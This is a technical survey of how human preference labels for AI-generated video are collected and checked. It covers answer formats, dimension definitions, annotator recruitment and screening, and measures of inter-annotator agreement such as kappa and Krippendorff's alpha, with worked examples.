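| Text alignment | 71.0 | 71.6 | 52.6 | 53.1 |

The overall lead of 2.4 points for pairwise comparison varies widely by dimension. With ties excluded, the lead was almost 8 points on motion and less than 1 on text alignment. This may be because the prompt gives annotators a fixed standard for text alignment. They can check whether the dog shakes itself without seeing another clip, but it is much harder to judge whether a gait deserves a 3 or a 4 without a comparison.

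When ties were counted, the model trained on scores did slightly better on visual quality and motion than the model trained on comparisons. It had learned from clips with equal scores, while the comparison model had trained only on pairs with a winner. Once Liu and colleagues added tied pairs to its training data, the comparison model did better on every dimension. The test also slightly favours that model, because the test labels are comparisons too. A test of whether clips were good enough to publish might have given a different result.

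### The case for scores

Scores have practical advantages that these accuracies don't measure, including fewer annotation tasks. Rating each clip in the VideoReward collection once would take 108,000 viewings per annotator, while judging the 182,000 pairs takes 364,000. Adding a thirteenth generator would require one new rating per prompt, compared with up to 12 new comparisons.

A score also shows when both clips are bad, and a team can compare scores across prompts to find the subjects on which a generator does worst. Scores suit some training methods too. Yang and colleagues collected ratings alongside pairs partly because one of their two training methods, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, only needs each clip to be labelled desirable or undesirable, without comparing it to another.

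Scores lose fine distinctions. This hardly matters for checking whether a generator still draws hands badly, but it is a serious loss for a reward model meant to choose between similar clips. Liu and colleagues' motion results show how large that loss can be.

### Yes/no checklists

A checklist replaces one difficult judgement with many easier ones. Xu and colleagues divided video quality into nine dimensions and 20 sub-dimensions. For each sub-dimension they wrote options that differ by degree, then broke these down into yes/no questions such as "Is the camera stable?" and "Are the details relatively refined?" There are 64 questions in total, and the guidelines define each judgement and give more than ten examples of it. The dataset has about two million answers on 33,000 videos, about 3,000 of them real.

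The answers alone don't show which clip people would prefer. A clip could get "yes" to 50 questions and still lose to one with 45 because it fails on something that viewers care about more. Xu and colleagues therefore collected overall preferences on 1,795 pairs and used them to give each question a weight. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the answer to question $i$ is yes and 0 if it is no. The probability that people prefer clip A to clip B is then

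$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{64} w_i\,(x_i^A - x_i^B)\right)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of question $i$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the DPO formula. The score of a single clip is the sum of the weights of the questions answered yes. A VLM trained on the human answers fills in the checklist for new clips.

This makes the score easy to inspect, since a developer can see which answers lowered a clip's score. Accuracy on GenAI-Bench also rose as Xu and colleagues used more of the questions. But the weights are the same for every prompt, so smooth movement counts as much in a still life as in a car chase. The weights also reproduce any skew in the overall preferences. Although the checklist covers how much objects move, VisionReward scored frozen copies above moving clips about 70% of the time in the test by Wu, Kag and colleagues described earlier.

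A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how severe a problem is. If the question is whether the camera is stable, a slight wobble and a violent shake both get a "no", unless another question separates them. *WorldJen* describes a related problem with AI judges, which tend to answer yes unless a failure is catastrophic, and has them answer on a 1–5 scale instead.

### Marking and describing faults

*GeneVA* (Kang, Silva and colleagues, 2025) records where in the picture something went wrong, which none of the formats so far does. It covers 16,356 clips, which three generators made from 5,452 prompts. Annotators first watched the whole clip. They then moved back and forth through it and, for each fault, chose a category (shape, motion, physics, visual artefact or other), described it in their own words and could draw a box around it. They drew the box in the frames where the fault began and ended,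 and the software filled in the frames between. Finally, they rated visual quality and the match with the prompt on separate 7-point scales.

For the dog's vanishing leg, an annotator using this method might draw a box around the hindquarters for half a second of the clip, choose the category "shape" and comment "back leg disappears". A developer can do more with that than with "A wins". The second-by-second labels in DenseDPO also show roughly when one clip was worse than the other, but not where in the picture or why.

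Kang and colleagues wanted annotators to mark the faults a typical viewer would notice, so they allowed at most five per clip. An unmarked area may therefore still contain a fault. Each clip also has only one set of ratings, so we can't tell whether a second annotator would have marked the same faults.

Boxes are a poor substitute for an overall judgement. Kang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.26 between a clip's quality rating and how much of the clip the boxes covered, across both the picture and its duration. Coverage therefore accounts for only about 7% of the variation in ratings. A small distortion on a face may bother people far more than a large one in the background. Locations are also hard to learn from. A detector they trained to find the faults had an average precision (a measure that reaches 1 when every fault is found with no false alarms) of only 0.13, even though they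 counted a box as correct when it overlapped the human one by just 25%.

Annotators can use written comments to describe things that the preset categories don't cover. But comments are slow to write and hard to count, since "leg vanishes", "three-legged dog" and "weird back end" may all describe the same fault. Some teams have a language model expand or standardise the comments, which adds another possible source of error.

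### Splitting the question into dimensions

Annotators can use most of these formats to judge the whole clip or one dimension at a time. Separate answers for each dimension let a developer see what improved and decide later how much each dimension should count. They only help if annotators know which faults belong to which dimension, so the guidelines matter as much as the answer format.

Liu and colleagues distinguished visual quality from motion quality by whether something changes over time. Under visual quality, annotators considered whether the image was plausible, sharp, detailed and attractive, and whether it contained anything disturbing. Under motion quality, they considered stability between frames, agreement with the laws of physics, smoothness, clean edges around moving things, and whether there was clear movement. Text alignment covered the subject, its actions, the setting,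 the style and the camera movement.

Yang and colleagues also used three dimensions, but different ones. *MJ-VIDEO* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used five, called aspects: alignment, safety, fineness (visual detail), coherence and consistency, and bias and fairness. The table shows where several common faults belong under each set of definitions.

| Fault | Liu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Tong and colleagues |
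|---|---|---|---|
| Deformed limb | Visual quality | Video faithfulness | Fineness |
| Flicker between frames | Motion quality | Not named | Coherence and consistency |
| Hardly any movement | Motion quality | Not named | Not named |
| Wrong number of animals | Text alignment | Semantic consistency | Alignment |
| Disturbing content | Visual quality | Not named | Safety |

"Motion" scores from different datasets therefore don't measure the same thing. Liu and colleagues explicitly told annotators to mark down nearly still clips, but a reward model trained on Yang and colleagues' labels for motion smoothness would not necessarily learn to do this.

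### Where dimensions leak into one another

Some overlap between criteria comes from their definitions. In the instructions for their reward model, Liu and colleagues put abnormal body structures under visual quality and missing body parts under motion quality, so the leg that vanishes in clip B could lower both scores. A dog that trots instead of running as prompted fails on text alignment, and an annotator may also find its motion too tame. Tong and colleagues define their bias criteria by whether a person's gender, age, race, job or education matches what one would expect from the caption, which nearly repeats the alignment question.

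Even when the definitions are clear, annotators can also let their impression of one dimension affect their rating of another, so Yang and colleagues told theirs to judge each dimension independently. Kang and colleagues' ratings may show this effect. Their annotators gave lower marks for visual quality to clips that they said didn't match the prompt: 3.60 against 4.27 for Pika, 3.80 against 4.45 for VideoCrafter2, and 5.00 against 5.46 for Sora.

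Annotators may be right to rate mismatched clips lower on quality, because a prompt that a generator can't follow may also lead it to produce a worse picture. They marked about 1.5 faults on average in the mismatched clips, compared with about 1 in the others. But someone annoyed by a missing object may look harder for faults or count the missing object as one. Researchers could test whether the prompt influences quality ratings by showing the same clips to one group with the prompt and to another without it, then comparing the ratings.

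### Seventy-two answers for one pair

Tong and colleagues divided the question further than the other teams discussed here. Their five aspects contain 28 criteria:

- Alignment: objects, attributes, actions, count and location.
- Safety: crime, shocking content, disgust, two kinds of sexual content, and political sensitivity.
- Fineness: distorted faces, limbs and objects, loss of focus, and motion blur.
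- Coherence and consistency: spatial arrangement, continuity of actions, disappearing objects, abrupt background changes, lighting and shadows, flicker, and drifting objects.
- Bias and fairness: gender, age, job, race and education.

The annotator reads the prompt, watches both clips and marks each one as good, average or bad on every criterion (56 answers). The annotator then scores each clip on each aspect (10 answers), chooses the better clip or "same" on each aspect (5 answers), and picks an overall preference (1 answer). That makes 72 answers per pair and about 390,000 for all 5,421 pairs.

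Asking for the overall verdict last may affect it. An annotator who has just worked through 28 criteria will probably give a more careful verdict than a casual viewer, but perhaps a less typical one. A flicker that nobody would otherwise have minded can seem important after a question about it.

Many of the answers also carry little information. Tong and colleagues tested whether AI models could correctly judge clips as good or bad on each criterion. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was correct on 0.8% of clips for lighting and shadows and 1.9% for spatial arrangement. With only two possible answers, accuracy that low almost certainly means that nearly all the clips had the same label and the model nearly always gave the other one. Annotators apparently found a lighting fault in about one clip in a hundred, so they spent most of their time on that question confirming that nothing was wrong. The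 model was right 36% of the time on continuity of actions, which suggests that this question distinguished good clips from bad ones far better.

Some aspects were still hard to learn despite the detailed criteria. Tong and colleagues trained a reward model on the criteria, with weights that depend on the prompt and clip, so coherence can count for more in a sports video and safety for more in a cartoon. On held-out pairs, the model matched people's preferences 79% of the time on alignment, but only 59% on fineness and 60% on coherence. These figures give half credit when the model scored both clips equally, and guessing would give 50%.

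## Who the annotators are and how they are trained and checked

Who can annotate depends on what they are asked to do. Almost anyone can tap the better of two clips on a phone, but annotators who must give 72 answers per pair, as in the collection by Tong and colleagues, need time to study the guidelines. The choice of annotators affects whose taste the labels record and how researchers can catch careless work.

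### Authors, students and colleagues

*Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 89 papers on video generation published since 2016. Of these, 44 used only automatic measures, and most of the others relied on annotators whom the researchers had recruited themselves, often without pay. Only eight papers described training annotators with instructions or examples, and only two measured agreement to check the labels. Nine described the annotation interface, but none released its code.

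Colleagues are easy to train, and researchers can ask them about strange answers. But Zhang et al. warn that volunteers take longer and tend to favour new models. Hiding the generators' names may not prevent this bias, because someone who has watched a model's output for months may recognise its look.

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, publishes a standard for television viewing tests known as BT.500. The standard, *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), excludes observers whose work on a system has given them detailed knowledge of it. Zhang and colleagues were less strict. Six of them helped with the annotation, and some of their institutions had developed generators in the test, although they state that they treated all the models equally.

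Small groups of annotators are another common weakness. BT.500 recommends at least 15 observers and labelling smaller studies "informal". Kou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Subjective-Aligned Dataset and Metric for Text-to-Video Quality Assessment*, had 27 people score 10,000 clips, and note that two earlier datasets, EvalCrafter and FETV, used three annotators each. Whether three is too few depends on the purpose. An average of three scores is a poor measure of one clip. A reward model that learns from 100,000 pairs can tolerate many random mistakes, but it can't correct for a preference that all three annotators share.

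### Paid crowds and professional teams

People on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk do small tasks for pay. They have more varied backgrounds than a laboratory's members, so Zhang and colleagues consider them better judges of subjective questions. They also have a reason to follow instructions, since careless work may go unpaid. Zhang and colleagues limited each of their 76 Mechanical Turk workers to 250 tasks, and the workers averaged 131.

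Professional annotators stay on a project longer, so they can learn detailed guidelines and discuss difficult cases. They suit collections with many dimensions or subtle differences. But the teams can be very small. The labels on the same-generator pairs in *Reward Lightning* reflect the taste of five people.

### A few quick answers from each of many people

Rapidata, an annotation company, distributes short tasks through mobile apps. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) reports over 2 million votes on generated images that the company collected from 144,292 people in 145 countries. Each pair of images got 26 votes on each of three questions, and the average person cast about 15 votes. The software translated the prompts into the language of each person's phone.

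A pool this large keeps any one person's taste from having much influence, and it includes people a university laboratory would never reach. It doesn't exactly match the world's population, since Africa was overrepresented, North America was underrepresented, and the annotators were relatively young.

Annotators also have little time for each judgement. A session on preference or plausibility had up to three pairs and took 12.5 seconds on average, or about four seconds per pair if all three appeared. Watching two 5-second clips in sequence would take up most of a session. Sessions are too short for detailed guidelines, so the questions have to be simple, such as "Which image do you prefer?"

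Voters also could not report problems, because the interface only let them choose an image. After the study, the researchers discovered that an error had corrupted 19 of the 282 prompts for one generator, which had produced bland or senseless images from them.

*GameLabel-10K* (2024), also an image dataset, got its labels from players of a mobile strategy game, who compared images instead of watching advertisements. Players who did badly on pairs with a clear answer lost access to the labelling task and had to watch advertisements again. The researchers briefly tried a tie button, but some players pressed it even when one image was clearly better. Offering ties may work better with trained annotators than with people who want to get back to a game.

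### Public voting sites

Voters on Arena get two free videos in return for comparing them. According to the site's help page, a user logs in, writes a prompt and waits up to 10 minutes for two clips, usually 5 to 8 seconds long, from anonymous generators. Arena (2026) requires users to view both clips before voting and, as of March 2026, allowed two generations per day. By Arena's counts, the site still gathered about 2,600 votes a day between early March and mid-May.

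Since voters write the prompts, they know what they wanted, which should help them judge text alignment. The prompts also cover things people actually ask for. But normally only the person who requested a pair votes on it, so there is no second vote to help distinguish a careless vote from an unusual preference.

The ranking also depends on who visits the site. Arena first ran its video comparisons on Discord, a chat platform, and later opened them to web visitors. When it announced the move, it told users to expect some changes in the rankings because the new audience would bring different languages and kinds of prompts. A generator can therefore move up or down the ranking without any change to the model.

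Artificial Analysis also runs a public video arena, but it bases its video rankings only on votes from its screened evaluators. Its ranking of image generators started with votes from the general public, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. For video, Artificial Analysis also writes its own prompts and spreads them evenly across uses and abilities, so popular subjects don't dominate the results. This gives it less evidence about what users would ask for.

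### What training changed in a controlled comparison

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training makes laboratory annotators as useful as a paid crowd. They generated clips with five models, including Gen2 and Pika, from about 200 prompts, which gave 2,000 pairs. Three groups labelled every pair on six questions, with five people from each group judging each pair:

- Untrained laboratory annotators saw only a short definition of each dimension.
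- Trained laboratory annotators first studied guidelines that split each dimension into two or three points, each with an example and an explanation of the right judgement. For motion quality, the points were whether movement looked natural and whether there was enough of it.
- The Mechanical Turk workers all had the site's "Master" status and received the same training.

The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. The last two columns mix crowd workers with laboratory annotators.

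| Dimension | Untrained lab | Trained lab | Crowd | Crowd and untrained lab | Crowd and trained lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.224 | 0.339 | 0.451 | 0.185 | 0.411 |
| Temporal quality | 0.178 | 0.288 | 0.369 | 0.131 | 0.340 |
| Motion quality | 0.164 | 0.321 | 0.249 | 0.088 | 0.338 |
| Text alignment | 0.145 | 0.236 | 0.366 | 0.069 | 0.327 |
| Ethical robustness | 0.055 | 0.107 | 0.177 | −0.057 | 0.100 |
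| Overall preference | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.297 | 0.167 | 0.281 |

The trained laboratory annotators agreed with each other more than the untrained ones did on every dimension. The trained annotators and the crowd also ranked the five generators in the same order, while the untrained group ranked them differently. Zhang and colleagues think the untrained annotators mostly misunderstood the definitions. The results for mixed groups fit this explanation, since untrained annotators agreed with the crowd even less than with each other.

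But agreement remained low after training, with an alpha of 0.339, so two trained people often gave different answers about the same pair. The rankings could still match because each one combined 10,000 votes per dimension, which cancelled out many individual differences. The votes are therefore adequate for ranking generators but not for giving each pair a reliable label.

The experiment also doesn't compare an untrained crowd with a trained one. The crowd had the same guidelines as the trained laboratory group, so their similar answers may come from the guidelines rather than a shared sense of what looks good. Each laboratory group had only five people, so one careless person could noticeably lower its agreement. On motion, trained annotators and crowd workers agreed more when mixed (0.338) than either group did by itself (0.321 and 0.249), which is hard to explain except by chance or by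 which people's answers entered the calculation.

### Practice rounds

Annotators in that study trained by reading guidelines and examples. *Reward Lightning* also had its five annotators practise on real pairs. Each annotator rated a pilot batch of 200 pairs alone, and then the group discussed the pairs they disagreed on. They repeated this until agreement stopped changing, and then began the main collection.

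Annotators need to rate alone first, because otherwise the group could follow whoever speaks first and the researchers wouldn't learn where people had disagreed. The discussion may show that a guideline is unclear. If two annotators disagree about the invented beach clips because one treats the vanishing leg as a motion fault and the other as a visual one, adding a sentence to the guidelines can settle it. If they disagree about whether a sharp picture is worth more than a lively run, clearer wording won't resolve it, and they have to compromise or adopt somebody's view.

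Agreement can also level off at a low value. More discussion probably won't help then, and the remaining differences may come from the clips or from real differences in taste. The researchers measured their final agreement on a separate sample of 1,000 pairs, so that the group's earlier discussion of the practice pairs could not inflate it.

### Hidden test pairs

Annotators who did well during practice may still get tired or start rushing. To catch this, researchers mix in pairs with a known answer and don't tell annotators which ones they are. In *Reward Lightning*, these made up 5% of the pairs, and the researchers discarded the data of any annotator who failed the checks.

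A project needs a larger share of test pairs when each person works only briefly. Suppose a session has 40 pairs, each with two possible answers, and one wrong answer on a test pair fails the session. If 5% of the pairs are tests, there are two, and someone clicking at random passes both a quarter of the time. With 20% there are eight, and the chance falls to 1 in 256. A professional who labels thousands of pairs soon completes plenty of tests even at 5%. Artificial Analysis, which accepts or rejects whole sessions from a large pool, uses about one pair in five as a test. In Rapidata's two-task sessions on text alignment, the first task is always a test, so half of the tasks produce no usable vote.

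Rapidata's app also makes annotators wait five seconds before continuing if they answer faster than the expected minimum, which removes most of the benefit of rushing. Artificial Analysis's 8-second viewing rule serves a similar purpose, although software can only detect that a clip has played, not whether anyone watched it.

Test pairs need an obvious answer so that annotators aren't penalized for honest disagreement. Artificial Analysis uses pairs with a strong consensus, and *GameLabel-10K* judged its players only on pairs with an unambiguous answer. These tests therefore identify people who aren't paying attention, but they reveal little about whether an attentive annotator can spot a brief fault, such as a hand that has six fingers for a fifth of a second. Researchers could test this with hidden pairs of clips that are identical except for a brief fault added to one, much as *IsoVRBench*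 tests reward models.

### Screening rules from television

Under BT.500, observers take eyesight and colour vision tests, then watch training clips that show the range of faults but don't appear in the real test. A session lasts half an hour at most. The first session begins with about five clips whose scores don't count, because people need a few examples before their standards settle. The remaining clips come in random order, arranged so that tiredness doesn't always affect the scores of the same clips.

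After the test, a statistical rule identifies erratic observers. For each clip, the researchers calculate the mean and standard deviation of everyone's scores. A score counts as extreme if it lies at least two standard deviations from the mean, provided that the scores roughly follow a normal distribution. If they don't, the limit is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.47, standard deviations. Let $P$ be the number of an observer's scores that are extremely high, $Q$ the number that are extremely low, and $L$ the number of all the observer's scores. The researchers remove the observer if

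$$\frac{P+Q}{L} > 0.05 \quad \text{and} \quad \left|\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}\right| < 0.3$$

Suppose an observer scores 200 clips, 12 of them extremely high and 10 extremely low. The first ratio is 0.11 and the second is 0.09, so the observer is excluded. If another observer gives 22 extremely low scores and no extremely high ones, the first ratio is still 0.11 but the second is 1, so this observer is kept. The second condition keeps observers who are consistently strict or lenient, since their scores still show which clips they consider better. Researchers can correct for strictness afterwards, as Kou and colleagues did by measuring each score against that person's own average and spread.

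*EduVQA* (Chen, Bu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the rule for generated videos that teach early mathematics. Its 19 annotators practised on separate clips, then scored each video from 1 to 5. The researchers discarded extreme scores. They also removed annotators with more than 5% extreme scores and retrained them before letting them return. They left out the rule's second condition, so their version can also remove an annotator who is strict but consistent. Discarding the scores farthest from the average also makes the remaining scores agree better, whether or not the discarded ones were mistakes.

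In a group smaller than 22, no score can exceed the limit of 4.47 standard deviations. The furthest a score can lie from the mean in a group of $N$ people is $(N-1)/\sqrt{N}$ standard deviations, because a single extreme score also increases the standard deviation. For 19 people the maximum is 4.13, so the rule couldn't discard any scores on the dimensions where Chen and colleagues used the 4.47 limit. Yet ITU recommends the rule only for groups of fewer than about 20 non-experts, and says to apply it only once per experiment. In groups that small, the rule can catch erratic scores only on clips where the scores are close to normally distributed.

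A group led by Zhi Li of Netflix has since developed improved screening methods, which now appear in a different ITU standard, P.910, according to ITS, a US government telecommunications laboratory.

None of this carries over directly to pairwise comparisons, because a choice between two clips has no distance from an average. Researchers can count how often an annotator votes against the majority, but on close pairs that may only show a minority taste. A better check may be to repeat some pairs later with the clips' positions swapped and see whether the annotator picks the same clip. BT.500 also suggests repeating some clips between sessions to check consistency.

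### Screen, player and prompt

Annotators can also disagree because their viewing conditions differ and they don't see the same details. The BT.500 standard calls for a dim room and a viewing distance that depends on the screen. For 1080p video, the best distance is 3.2 times the height of the picture, where someone with normal sight can just make out single pixels. A widescreen clip on a phone held upright is about 4 centimetres high, so the viewer would have to hold the phone about 13 centimetres away. At a normal distance, the viewer can't see small faults, such as malformed fingers. That may be fine if the goal is to learn what people like on their phones, but not if the data will be used to train a reward model to detect those faults.

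The standard also requires researchers to switch off all motion processing on household televisions. Many sets insert extra frames to make movement smoother, which could hide the stutter annotators are supposed to judge.

Most annotators of generated video work on their own screens, so researchers mainly control the video player. Artificial Analysis plays both clips at full size in a single player and lets evaluators switch between them. Evaluators see more detail than they would with two half-width clips side by side, but they have to remember one clip while watching the other. Artificial Analysis's public voting page has keys for pausing and restarting. Replaying clips should help annotators find brief faults, but it may also lead them to mark clips down for faults that an ordinary viewer would never notice.

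Researchers disagree about whether to convert all clips to the same format. Kou and colleagues converted theirs to 512 × 512 pixels and 16 frames at 4 frames per second. This removes clues about which generator made a clip, but annotators can hardly judge smoothness at that frame rate. Zhang and colleagues only scaled the clips to the same height, because a common frame rate would take away the advantage of generators that produce smoother video. Artificial Analysis never enlarges low-resolution clips, but it does adjust every soundtrack to a similar loudness so that a generator can't win just by being louder. It asks evaluators to use headphones when the test includes sound.

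Showing annotators the prompt can also change their answers. Rapidata showed it only when asking about text alignment, not preference or plausibility, and displayed it word by word so that people would read it. This keeps annotators from giving a picture lower marks for beauty because it lacks an object the prompt asked for. But annotators who can't see the prompt may also prefer an attractive clip of the wrong thing, so overall preferences collected with and without the prompt measure different things. Artificial Analysis gives evaluators more guidance, showing them short hints about what to look for in each pair.

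### Removing errors or teaching taste

These hints, like guidelines and practice rounds, draw attention to some qualities and away from others. Sometimes this clearly removes errors. For example, an annotator who thinks that temporal quality means the length of the clip will label more accurately after an explanation. Pointing out faults that anyone would then recognise also makes the labels more accurate.

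The benefit of training is less clear for overall preference, where annotators choose the clip they like better. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agreement rose from 0.195 without training to 0.284 with it. Some of the increase may come from people paying closer attention. But the guidelines also told them to consider originality, emotional and intellectual value, and the other five dimensions, so the trained group may have learned to prefer the same things. *Reward Lightning* states that the discussions in its practice rounds were meant to unify the annotators' subjective standards.

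Researchers could separate the two effects by collecting votes on the same pairs from a small trained group, a small untrained group and a very large untrained public. If training mainly removes errors, the trained group should predict the public's choices better than the small untrained group does. If training mainly teaches the researchers' taste, the trained group's members should agree with each other more but predict the public's choices no better, or even worse. Zhang and colleagues' crowd can't serve as the untrained public because it had studied the guidelines.

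For its final comparison, *Reward Lightning* used five expert evaluators who had not labelled any of the training data, and showed them unnamed clips in random order. Using new evaluators provides some protection against favouring a generator that has only learned the habits of the five original annotators, since it would probably do worse with other people. But both groups were experts, and could share preferences that most viewers don't have.

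High agreement among trained annotators shows that they apply the same standard, but that standard may have gaps. Wu, Kag and colleagues' guidelines for ordinary pairs left out the amount of movement, while Liu and colleagues' included it. Two teams, each thoroughly trained on one of these sets, might agree among themselves about the invented beach clips, yet one team could prefer the steady trot and the other the lively run.

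## How agreement among annotators is calculated

Zhang and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to compare trained and untrained annotators. Other teams use other measures, which can give very different figures for the same votes. In the invented example below, five annotators judge four pairs of clips, choosing A, B or a tie for each. Their agreement ranges from 0.23 to 0.95, depending on the measure.

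| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Annotator 5 | Votes for A, tie, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | A | A | A | A | A | 5, 0, 0 |
| Pair 2 | A | A | A | tie | B | 3, 1, 1 |
| Pair 3 | B | B | tie | B | B | 0, 1, 4 |
| Pair 4 | tie | A | A | tie | B | 2, 2, 1 |

### Raw agreement and relaxed match

Raw agreement is how often two annotators give the same answer to the same item. Five annotators allow ten such comparisons for each pair of clips. All ten match on pair 1, three on pair 2, six on pair 3 and two on pair 4, so raw agreement is 21 out of 40, or 0.525. In general, if $n$ annotators judge each item and $n_{ij}$ of them give item $i$ the answer $j$, agreement on that item is

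$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

and raw agreement $\bar{P}$ is the average of $P_i$ over all items.

Even a simple percentage of agreement depends on how agreement is defined. All five annotators agree on only 25% of the pairs, but 70% of the votes match the most common answer for their pair.

For scores on a scale, researchers often report relaxed match, which also counts scores that are close but not equal. *Analytic Score Optimization for Multi Dimension Video Quality Assessment* (2026) defines it as the share of score pairs that differ by at most one point. *VideoScore2* (2025) uses the share of videos for which all the annotators' scores are within one point of each other. If B, tie and A in the example are scored as 1, 2 and 3, the first definition gives 87.5% and the second gives 50%.

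Even when two people pick scores at random, they land within one point of each other 52% of the time on a five-point scale and 62.5% of the time on a four-point scale. *VEFX-Bench* (2026), a collection of edited videos with four-point scores, reports both exact agreement (72–87%) and agreement within one point (over 91%), which helps readers judge how much of the agreement comes from the wider margin.

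### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is raw agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement that random answers would produce. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance, and negative when it is below chance. The versions of kappa differ in how they calculate $P_e$.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators who judge the same items. It calculates the agreement expected by chance from each annotator's own answers. If $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of their answers that fall in category $k$, then $P_e = \sum_k p_{1k}p_{2k}$. Kappa suits a study such as *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), in which two researchers independently coded the same 100 clips from OpenAI's Sora 2. In the example, annotators 1 and 4 match on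 three of the four pairs, and so do annotators 2 and 3. But kappa is 0.64 for annotators 1 and 4 and only 0.43 for annotators 2 and 3, because annotators 2 and 3 both choose A three times out of four and would often match by chance.

With five annotators there are ten such kappas, ranging here from −0.09 to 0.64. Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's answers into a single figure. If $p_j$ is the share of all answers that are $j$, the agreement expected by chance is $P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$. Half of the 20 answers are A, 20% are ties and 30% are B, so $P_e$ is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.38. The observed agreement is 0.525, so kappa is (0.525 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or 0.23. This means the annotators achieved 23% of the possible improvement over chance. Fleiss' kappa also works when different people judge different items, as long as each item gets the same number of answers.

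Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) point out in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* that Fleiss' kappa does not reduce to Cohen's when there are two annotators. Annotator 2 chooses A three times and B once, while annotator 5 does the reverse, and they agree on two of the four pairs. Cohen's kappa for them is 0.20, but Fleiss' is 0 because pooling their answers raises chance agreement from 0.375 to 0.5. Cohen's formula therefore gives a higher figure to annotators with opposite leanings, even though those leanings are themselves a disagreement.

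Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement $D_o$ is 1 − 0.525 = 0.475 in the example. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the probability that two votes drawn at random from the 20 differ, which is 0.653. Alpha is therefore 0.27. It is slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa because a vote can't be drawn twice, whereas Fleiss' formula works as if the supply of votes were infinite. If every item has the same number of answers and $T$ is their total,

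$$\alpha = 1 - (1-\kappa)\frac{T-1}{T}$$

With 5,000 answers, the gap between the two is at most about 0.0002 for any positive kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha is a safer choice than Fleiss' kappa for crowdsourced votes, where the number of people who answer each item often varies. Alpha can use every item with at least two answers, but researchers using Fleiss' kappa must drop any item that some annotators skipped. When Zapf and colleagues deleted half of the answers at random in three simulated datasets, Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20% each time and alpha by less than 1%.

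### When the answers have an order

The calculations so far are nominal, which means that any two different answers count as equally far apart. But one annotator choosing A and another choosing a tie is a milder disagreement than A against B. Ordinal alpha takes this into account by weighting each disagreement between answers $c$ and $k$ by

$$\delta_{ck}^2 = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c+n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

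where $n_g$ is the number of times that annotators gave answer $g$, and the sum runs over all answers from $c$ to $k$ in order. In the example, the weight is 25 between B and a tie, 49 between a tie and A, and 144 between A and B. Using the weighted averages for $D_o$ and $D_e$ raises alpha from 0.27 to 0.47.

Alpha can change greatly depending on whether the answers are treated as nominal or ordinal data. Zapf and colleagues had four pathologists assess breast cancer samples, and for one measure with ten levels, alpha was 0.20 as nominal data and 0.81 as ordinal data. They consider the ordinal figure correct for answers given on an ordered scale. Scores from 1 to 5 are ordered, while types of fault, such as "shape" and "physics", are not. A, tie and B can reasonably count as ordered, but researchers have to report that choice. Alpha also has an interval version, which uses the squared difference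 between the numbers. A worked example in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives 0.743, 0.815 and 0.849 for the same answers treated as nominal, ordinal and interval data.

For two annotators, weighted kappa does a similar job by giving partial credit for near agreement.

### Ties and the number of possible answers

A tie option can raise or lower agreement. If two clips look almost the same, annotators can all call them a tie, where a forced choice would make them guess. Agreement falls if annotators differ in how big a difference they need to see before naming a winner. On pair 4, annotators 1 and 4 may have noticed the same small advantage for clip A as annotators 2 and 3 but decided it was too small to count.

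Ties explain much of the disagreement in the example. Excluding the four tie votes and keeping the other 16 raises nominal alpha from 0.27 to 0.50. Removing the tie button might not have produced the same result, because the annotators who pressed it would have had to guess.

The number of possible answers also affects kappa. Suppose two annotators each find the right answer 85% of the time, all answers are equally common, and mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Kappa is then 0.49 with two possible answers, 0.60 with three and 0.66 with five. It rises because annotators are less likely to match by chance when there are more answers. Merging categories after the vote also changes the agreement score. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a dataset of arguments that leave a step unstated, calculates alpha with both two and three classes,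 and the results differ by between 0.006 and 0.108 depending on the batch.

### When one answer dominates

Rare answers can make kappa very low even when raw agreement is high. In the collection by Tong and colleagues, only about one clip in a hundred seems to have had a lighting fault. Suppose two annotators each flag 1% of the clips for this fault, but never the same ones. They agree on the 98% of clips that neither flagged, yet kappa is −0.01.

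Gwet's AC1 is an alternative that reacts less to such imbalance. It uses the kappa formula with a different estimate of chance agreement:

$$P_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

where $K$ is the number of possible answers. For the two annotators who never flag the same clip, AC1 is 0.98. Real data can show a similar gap. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a paper on calibrating the judgements of language models, human annotators answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time. Kappa for that question was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846.

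The kappa of −0.01 is the more useful figure for someone who wants to train a detector for lighting faults, because the two annotators did not agree on a single fault. AC1 is more useful for confirming that most clips are clean.

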